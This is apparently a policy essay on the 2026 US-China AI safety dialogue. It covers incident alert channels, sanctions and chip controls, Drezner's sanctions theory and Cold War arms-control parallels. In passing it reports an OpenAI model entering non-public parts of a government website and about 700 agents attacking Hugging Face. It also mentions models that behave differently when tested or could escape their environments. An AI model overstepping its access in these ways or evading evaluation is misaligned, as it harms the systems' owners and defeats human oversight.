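| Who attends the dialogue? | Bessent, Greer, He and Li met in September | Later delegations, and any role for laboratories |
| What triggers an alert? | The US proposed incidents that affect national security | Whether China accepts this test, and which incidents meet it |
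| How fast must an alert come, and what must it contain? | Bessent wants prompt warnings | Any deadline or required contents |
| Who sends and receives alerts? | Nothing | Staffing on both sides |
| What must the other government do? | Nothing | Any duty to reply, investigate or help |
| Is any of this binding? | Bessent presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty | Any penalty for keeping quiet |

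As soon as the White House published its fact sheet, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the threshold for alerts was missing. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the threshold was still missing, as were staffing and follow-up.

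Two incidents from the summer show why the threshold for an alert is hard to set. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached any patient's records. In July about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither incident harmed China, so a rule limited to direct threats to the other country would have required no alert. But if the agents had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American cyberattack. A quick message from Washington would be most useful in that situation, but Beijing would also find it hard to believe.

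In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about this sort of mistake and argues that the two countries need shared criteria for notifying each other and a common idea of how to respond. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel could still work between governments that distrust each other, because they need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities. He suggested named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures.

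Earlier channels have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Both times, the Americans had somebody to call but Chinese officials chose not to answer, and better rules about thresholds would not have changed that.

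The governments also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo said on 28 September that China was willing to continue the dialogue, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

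### Sanctions in October, chips in November

Some Chinese participants wanted the November exchange to settle the details. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the negotiations who said that the September talks had very little time. The post proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would bring the channel much closer to a binding agreement than anything Bessent had described.

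On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities over Google's trade secrets. These were the first American sanctions on Chinese AI companies since the dialogue began. China's commerce ministry protested but still supported the dialogue.

Preparations seem to have continued. On 23 October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors that the two countries should jointly discuss rules and standards for AI that could apply worldwide (Xinhua). The same day, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) cited sources saying that the governments were trying to make AI cooperation one of the results of the Shenzhen meeting.

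Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents (Sputnik). According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he also said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the governments planned to exchange best practices for testing. China's public list of results had mentioned none of these subjects.

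Six days later BIS announced the rule on remote access to chips, and China's ministries promised countermeasures. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI in a speech to Asia-Pacific business leaders on 18 November. American officials expected his meeting with Trump to focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

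### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes it as warm. Two claims about AI came out of the meeting, both made by Americans in television interviews.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)), so the guardrails commit neither country to anything. The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulations to control the technology and would not allow them.

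Bessent made a more specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a commander had ordered the attack. Without a published text, outsiders can't tell which version Xi accepted, if either.

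In the same interview, Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement and that the US had reduced China's remote access to chips. Three days later, BIS listed Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies.

### Did the November exchange take place?

The available evidence does not show that the dialogue expected in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date. A week later, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin article still described the next dialogue as due in November. The promised dialogue it referred to was evidently not the leaders' conversation.

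The officials may have met privately in the last week of November, or the meeting may have been postponed. Either government could also claim that the Shenzhen conversation kept their promise, since both had promised only an "exchange". Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives their officials another chance to meet.

A missed deadline alone would not show that the chip rule had damaged the talks, because the governments had named no date even before BIS announced the rule. But it would limit what anyone can conclude about how well the dialogue withstands enforcement, because the New York session took place before the October sanctions, the chip rule and the Megaspeed listings. If the November exchange did not happen, there has been no session of the dialogue since Washington moved from threats to penalties, although the presidents have met.

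### Was the July warning wrong?

China condemned the accusations, but the New York talks and the Washington summit both went ahead on schedule. Reuters had reported in July that analysts thought the threats themselves could cause the dialogue to break down.

Triolo's own warning was more careful. He expected trouble if the United States punished enough Chinese companies severely enough for China to retaliate. That had not happened by early December. Washington had taken only milder measures, and had not listed or blocked DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, so the survival of the talks doesn't test his prediction.

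The record would also look much the same whether the dialogue was sturdy or fragile. Suppose an observer in July thought it equally likely that sanctions on DeepSeek would end the dialogue and that they would not. Suppose too that a fragile dialogue had a 90 per cent chance of surviving the milder measures, and a sturdy one 95 per cent. These numbers are invented. If the dialogue then survived, the observer should raise the probability that it was sturdy to:

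(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 51 per cent

That is barely a change from 50 per cent, because both kinds of dialogue would usually survive mild measures. The evidence is even weaker if officials chose those measures because they expected Beijing to tolerate them. That was probably part of their reasoning, since the administration held back its strongest measures mainly to protect the trade truce.

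Earlier disputes give some support to Triolo's reasoning. In 2023 China refused a meeting between the two countries' defence ministers in Singapore while its own minister, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions over purchases of Russian weapons. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing has thus been willing to give up security talks over a separate grievance. Neither case is a close match, because a sanction on a serving minister is also a personal insult, and Taiwan matters far more to Beijing than any AI company does. Still, the two cases make it hard to assume that the AI dialogue would have survived the blocking of DeepSeek.

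### Did enforcement change the talks?

The negotiators became more senior as enforcement increased. A foreign ministry department head led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it in New York. Enforcement is unlikely to be the reason, because He Lifeng and Bessent were already negotiating the trade truce and could add AI to meetings they would have held anyway. Models had also become much more dangerous since 2024, which gave senior officials more reason to take part.

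Enforcement had a clearer effect on the agenda, mostly by keeping subjects off it. China had complained about American restrictions in Geneva, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main aims in September. Greer's exclusion meant China could not trade safety commitments for chips in the AI talks. The American grievance also seems to have had little effect on the outcome. Asia Times had expected intellectual property near the top of the agenda, but neither government's account of the AI dialogue mentions distillation. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the two sides could take it up at later meetings, once they trusted each other more.

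This separation may have helped the talks to start, since neither side had to give up its position on chips or copying to discuss incidents. It also leaves out the AI companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, called private-sector involvement a missing element of the alert system. Companies run the models, so they will usually know of an incident before their governments do. Moonshot would have to tell Beijing about a dangerous failure before Beijing could tell Washington, and it might hesitate if it thought American officials would use the details to build a case for sanctions. No official has said whether information from the channel could be used as evidence for enforcement.

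The talks became more ambitious during the year, at least on the American side. In May Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models from criminals, in September of reporting incidents, and in November of testing models before release. The Hugging Face attack is a more likely cause than any sanction. The lack of detail also has explanations other than enforcement, including Trump's dislike of AI rules and Kratsios's fear of global governance. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks distrust could slow even modest technical exchanges. New penalties would presumably add to that distrust, but the public record doesn't show by how much.

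The more important change may be that the talks are now tied to the wider US–China relationship, including trade. Guo called the dialogue integral to "strategic stability", a phrase both governments had adopted for their whole relationship in May (the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) has the American version). By China's account, the dialogue also operates under the trade mechanism. Because the same officials manage tariffs and rare earths, both governments have more to lose by walking out of the AI talks, but the talks are also exposed to trade disputes. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed over rare earths or soybeans, the AI dialogue could collapse too, even if Washington had never sanctioned a leading laboratory.

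## Does pressure make a safety agreement more or less likely?

The effect of pressure depends mostly on what the two governments are trying to agree on. American pressure probably does little to prevent a system of incident alerts, since neither country would have to give up much. A limit on AI development would be much harder to negotiate while Washington was also trying to keep China behind, unless Washington offered to ease some of its controls. Specialists disagree about whether pressure helps the talks, harms them, or can be kept separate from them.

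### Pressure as leverage

The case for pressure is that sanctions give Beijing something to bargain for, provided Washington can lift them. An analyst at the Law Reform Institute, in Just Security, lists the elements of this leverage as a developed record of evidence, named companies, a credible threat and room to negotiate if the laboratories stop distilling American models.

The trade truce gives this view some support. In 2025 China eased its rare-earth restrictions in deals that also removed American controls, so both governments do bargain over such measures. Beijing may not need existing controls lifted. Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* suggested before the May summit that Xi might want a limit on American technology controls, to stop them growing into broader containment. Washington would give up less by promising not to add controls than by removing existing ones.

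In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a more ambitious version, in which the worst adversaries would be isolated until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". The Cairo Review quotes the passage in order to reject it.

However, the Just Security proposal's demands concern distillation, so a laboratory could meet all of them without making its models any safer. If Washington offered sanctions relief in exchange for safety commitments instead, it would have less left to offer for an end to distillation.

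### Pressure as a cause of distrust

Paul Triolo, the consultant who warned in July that Chinese retaliation could end the dialogue, argued the opposite in that 2025 Cairo Review essay. He wrote that no global safety regime can work without China's government and companies, and that American controls were preventing one. He also feared that secrecy and rivalry could lead to war, because if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might attack their data centres or move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips.

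Chinese officials say they see American safety proposals as containment. After Amodei's September essay proposed a slowdown alongside continued chip limits, the foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

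Some American supporters of the talks have given Beijing another reason to be careful. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is going. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her as asking whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read this might well tell the Americans as little as possible.

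But Triolo's claim that American policy would "continue to preclude" progress was too strong, because the two governments set up a dialogue a year later while the controls were still in place. Chinese experts have also kept publishing on safety. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a new report from a committee of the World Internet Conference, a body affiliated with China's internet regulator. The report assesses AI risks in much the same terms as Western researchers do. Sharing the details of an embarrassing failure would be better evidence of Beijing's openness than publishing a general framework, which is easy to do.

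### Keeping safety and sanctions apart

The remaining view is that rivals can restrict each other's technology and still discuss common dangers. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his version "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks because it served its own interests, whatever the other did. Meetings would help each country learn better methods and find out what the other was doing.

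Sheehan thinks trust is unrealistic and unnecessary. American officials shouldn't simply believe a Chinese official who says Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", but they can ask detailed questions and judge whether the other side has put real work into the problem. He would also share some safety techniques even if they made a rival's models slightly more capable. One that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

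One argument against trading safety commitments for chips is that a government that adopted safety measures only as a concession would carry them out half-heartedly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also argues for keeping export controls out of the safety talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, supports talks on the same terms, even though he wants the controls tightened and MacCarthy thinks they mainly push China towards self-sufficiency.

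The drawback is that talks of this kind can produce only what each government was already willing to do alone, so they can't deliver a restraint that either country would accept only if the other did too. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough.

### What issue linkage can and cannot do

Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. It can produce deals that separate talks would not. Suppose the United States wants to inspect Chinese data centres and China wants to buy better chips. The numbers are invented and show what each country would gain or lose.

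| Deal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections alone | +5 | −3 |
| Chip sales alone | −2 | +4 |
| Both together | +3 | +1 |

China would refuse inspections on their own and the United States would refuse chip sales on their own, but both would gain from a deal that combined the two. A rule keeping chips off the agenda would prevent that deal.

If American officials expected China to use the chips in a future military confrontation, and put the harm from selling them at 6, the package would be worth −1 to the United States and would fail. Linkage also creates a risk that a quarrel over chip sales will stop the inspections. Whether linkage is worth trying therefore depends a lot on how much conflict each country expects.

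### The sanctions paradox

The political scientist Daniel Drezner built a theory of sanctions around that expectation. He set it out in an article, *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner 1998), and developed it into a book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999). He calls the country that threatens sanctions the sender and the country it threatens the target.

A country that expects more conflict with a rival is quick to impose sanctions, because it wants to weaken the rival and look tough. If the rival also expects more conflict, it concedes little, because a concession now would strengthen its opponent and invite more demands. Countries are therefore most willing to impose sanctions when they have the least to gain from them.

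A simplified version of the logic (not Drezner's own equations) needs three quantities. Let T be what sanctions would cost the target and S what they would cost the sender. Let k be how much each country minds the other's gains, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as its own losses). The sender is willing to carry out the sanctions if the harm to its rival matters more to it than its own cost:

k × T ≥ S

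The target compares giving in with holding out. A concession of size x hurts it twice, once as its own loss and again, multiplied by k, as its rival's gain. Holding out costs it T, but it takes some comfort in the sender's cost. It will therefore concede no more than:

x = (T − k × S) ÷ (1 + k)

With T set at 100, this reproduces the pattern that Drezner predicts:

| Sender's cost (S) | Expected conflict (k) | Will the sender act? | Largest concession | Drezner's prediction |
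|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | Yes | 82 | Significant concessions |
| 10 | 0.8 | Yes | 51 | Moderate concessions |
| 70 | 0.2 | No | None | No attempt at coercion |
| 70 | 0.8 | Yes | 24 | Minor concessions |

The United States and China expect a lot of conflict with each other, and China's control of rare earths makes American sanctions expensive for Americans. That puts them near the bottom row, where Washington can expect only minor concessions. If the sender's cost rose to 90, even a determined rival would not impose sanctions, because 0.8 × 100 is only 80. This resembles what happened in 2026, when officials threatened the leading laboratories but did not sanction them.

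Drezner contrasts two cases from the early 1990s. UN sanctions cut Iraq's national output by about half, yet Saddam Hussein gave up no Kuwaiti territory until an American-led coalition drove his army out. Israel, an American ally, faced a much smaller penalty when Washington withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees over new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli government resisted and lost an election, and its successor agreed to freeze new settlements.

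Rivals sometimes make large concessions. *How not to sanction* (Drezner 2022) cites Libya, which gave up its unconventional weapons programmes in the early 2000s, and Iran, which accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Bargaining theories of sanctions have also had mixed results in tests. Morgan and Kobayashi found no support for the predictions of a different bargaining model, and in their data the two sides seemed to pay very little attention to each other. Drezner's theory is therefore a reason to keep demands modest, but it does not prove that Beijing would reject larger ones.

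Sanctions on Moonshot would hurt a company, but only the Chinese government can sign a safety agreement. For that pressure to produce an agreement, Beijing would have to value Moonshot's recovery enough to make a concession in return.

### What makes a threat bargainable?

A target can bargain over sanctions only if it knows what the sender wants, can show it has complied, and believes the sender will then lift the sanctions. Drezner's account of Iran shows why each condition matters.

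By 2012 sanctions had halved Iran's oil export revenue. In 2015 Iran agreed to specific nuclear limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, although Iran had been complying. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, then made 12 demands, eight of them unrelated to the nuclear programme, and many observers concluded that he wanted a new government in Tehran. Iran's oil exports fell by more than 80 per cent, but it expanded its nuclear work instead of meeting the demands. The estimated time it needed to build a bomb fell from a year to a few weeks.

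Iraq ended its banned weapons programmes in the 1990s but failed to prove it, because Saddam Hussein wanted neighbouring countries to believe he still had them. The sanctions therefore stayed in place.

American measures on Chinese AI vary a lot by these standards.

| Measure | Is there a demand China could meet? | Could Washington check compliance? | Is a promise of relief believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
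| Threatened sanctions over distillation | Yes, stop copying, though without detailed terms | Poorly, since less visible traffic may mean better hiding | Partly, because one agency can block removal from the Entity List |
| Suspended Affiliates Rule | Yes, keep to the trade truce | Fairly well, through shipments and purchases | Yes, for a few months at a time |
| Limits on advanced chips and remote access | No general condition for lifting them | Not applicable | No, if the aim is to preserve a lead |

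The chip limits are the hardest to bargain over because their main purpose is containment. An official who shares Chhabra's view of chips as the key to the American lead has no reason to restore China's access if Beijing improves its safety testing. Drezner advises governments to decide at the outset whether they want to coerce or contain a target. Washington seems to want to coerce the laboratories over distillation and contain China over chips. Pursuing both aims can make sense only if Beijing can tell which measures it could get lifted.

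Congress could make promises of relief less believable. MacCarthy reported in November that the Senate's version of the defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. That would make it harder for a president to offer China chips on his own authority. Drezner recommends that sanctions expire unless legislators renew them, because voting for sanctions is politically easier than voting to cancel them. The Affiliates Rule, by contrast, returns automatically unless BIS extends its suspension, which keeps pressure on Beijing but also forces the two governments to renegotiate every few months.

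### What happened in the Cold War?

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated major arms agreements during a Western technology embargo. From 1949, the United States and its allies coordinated the embargo through a committee called CoCom, which restricted sales of military and advanced civilian technology to the Soviet bloc. Drezner calls the embargo the best example of sanctions that weakened a rival without causing undue hardship to its people.

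The CoCom embargo was still in force in May 1972, when President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements. These limited missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. But Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger deliberately linked arms control to trade, and the two countries reached deals on grain and trade later that year. SALT I shows that rivals can sign an arms agreement during an embargo, though these two might not have done so without some hope of economic benefits.

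Those benefits were soon in dispute. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975, denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Soviet officials had privately been willing to let more Jews leave, but they rejected the trade agreement once Congress made this a public condition. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, much as Drezner's theory would predict. The arms talks continued, and President Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979.

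After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter restricted grain sales and asked the Senate to put off ratifying SALT II. The sanctions can't be blamed for the treaty's failure, because they were a response to the invasion and the treaty was already in political trouble in Washington. Both governments still largely kept to its limits until 1986. President Reagan lifted the grain embargo in 1981, under pressure from American farmers, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Other targets could reasonably conclude that they might outlast an American embargo.

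An episode from 1987 is even closer to the chip disputes. Americans learned that a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. Furious members of Congress demanded sanctions on Toshiba. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nevertheless signed a treaty that December abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles.

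The Cold War record therefore supports keeping safety talks separate from sanctions. Arms control continued through embargoes, a trade dispute and a smuggling scandal, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan halted the ratification of SALT II. A crisis over Taiwan would threaten AI safety talks more than a new Entity List designation would.

RAND found that earlier engagement also made it easier for Americans to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, while a lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. This suggests that even an unproductive AI dialogue may be worth continuing.

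### Where the comparison fails

Missiles were much easier to count than AI models. American and Soviet satellites could photograph silos and submarines, and the SALT agreements barred each country from interfering with the other's monitoring. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending videos. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, says arms control is not a suitable framework for AI at this stage because perceptions of the risks differ and the necessary data is lacking.

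The balance of power is also different. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so a freeze left both with a large arsenal. A freeze on AI computing would leave China far behind. Nuclear missiles also had no commercial value, whereas a country that limits AI may give up economic growth and medical advances.

The Cold War embargo and arms talks mostly dealt with different things, although CoCom restricted some technology useful for weapons. Chip controls, by contrast, restrict the main input to the technology that the two countries would be trying to limit. China also has far more power to retaliate than the Soviet Union did, because American factories never depended on Soviet exports as they depend on Chinese rare earths. These differences make it harder to keep trade restrictions separate from negotiations than it was in the Cold War,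 at least for an agreement that goes beyond sharing information.

### Alerts, testing and limits

The three main kinds of agreement need very different amounts of cooperation.

| Agreement | Trust | Verification | Relief from controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Enough to take a warning seriously | Little for a warning, but silence is hard to detect | None, though China may want assurances about how Washington uses the information |
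| Shared testing | Enough to discuss methods | Repeating each other's tests | No chips, but possibly licences for listed laboratories |
| Limits on development | Little if inspections are good, a great deal if not | Continuous checks on chips and data centres | Probably some, or China would be agreeing to stay behind |

Alerts are the least demanding of the three. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", which could start with limited details and public information before anyone negotiates detailed rules. If the US promised not to use alerts as evidence for sanctions, Beijing would be less reluctant to report failures, but US officials may not want to give up evidence of a serious violation.

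Shared testing is easier with open Chinese models than with closed American ones, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. The two sides could still compare methods, and Sheehan suggests comparing ways to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test and ways to build secure environments that a model can't escape. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts on both delegations. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent specialists, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

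Limits on development would require far more from both governments. McGuire wants the talks to aim for some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities. The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a simpler bargain in which both countries limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. The idea is that self-improving AI will need enormous amounts of new computing power, so even a crude limit would delay it significantly.

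An advantage of a power limit is that large data centres are hard to hide. But the same limit would affect the two countries unequally, because the United States already has far more computing capacity and its better chips do more computing per gigawatt. China would probably ask for a larger allowance, better chips or both. Negotiators could not follow the advice to keep export controls out of safety talks, because a limit in gigawatts means little unless they also discuss the chips that use the power.

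There are few signs of a safety agreement between the United States and China. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described their AI competition as barely controlled and saw little prospect of an arms control agreement.

### Can chip controls help with verification?

Chip controls could help inspectors because they give governments a reason to find out who has the chips. The Chip Security Act, also in the Senate's defence bill, would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling.

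One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted computer sends it a coded message and measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a computer in Singapore gets an answer in ten milliseconds, the message made the round trip in that time, so the chip can be no further away than:

300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres

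The chip therefore can't be in mainland China. The test doesn't show what the chip is calculating, but someone who knows how many chips a site has can estimate the most computing it could do. Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 in a large training run might manage about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 30,000 of them would need about 96 days to reach the limit. An inspector who could count the chips and visit every month would have a good chance of noticing such a run. A count would become less useful as training became more efficient, because developers could build a more dangerous model with the same number of operations.

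The controls also make verification harder. They encourage China to use Huawei's chips, which American companies cannot track. Smuggled Nvidia chips are another obstacle, because a company that declared them to an inspector would be admitting that they were smuggled. An agreement might need an amnesty for chips already in China, which would be very unpopular in Congress.

Beijing also has reason to distrust tracking that only Washington controls. MacCarthy writes that Chinese authorities see dependence on American chips as a vulnerability that the United States could exploit at any time. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

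A tracking system built to enforce export controls would also give China no information about American data centres, which hold most of the world's advanced chips. To verify a mutual limit, China would need to inspect those centres too, or rely on inspectors both governments accepted. The most promising trade might be to sell China some additional chips if both countries put comparable data centres under the same monitoring. China would gain computing power, and the United States would learn more about how China used it. But the United States would have to let foreigners inspect its most valuable AI facilities and accept a smaller lead.
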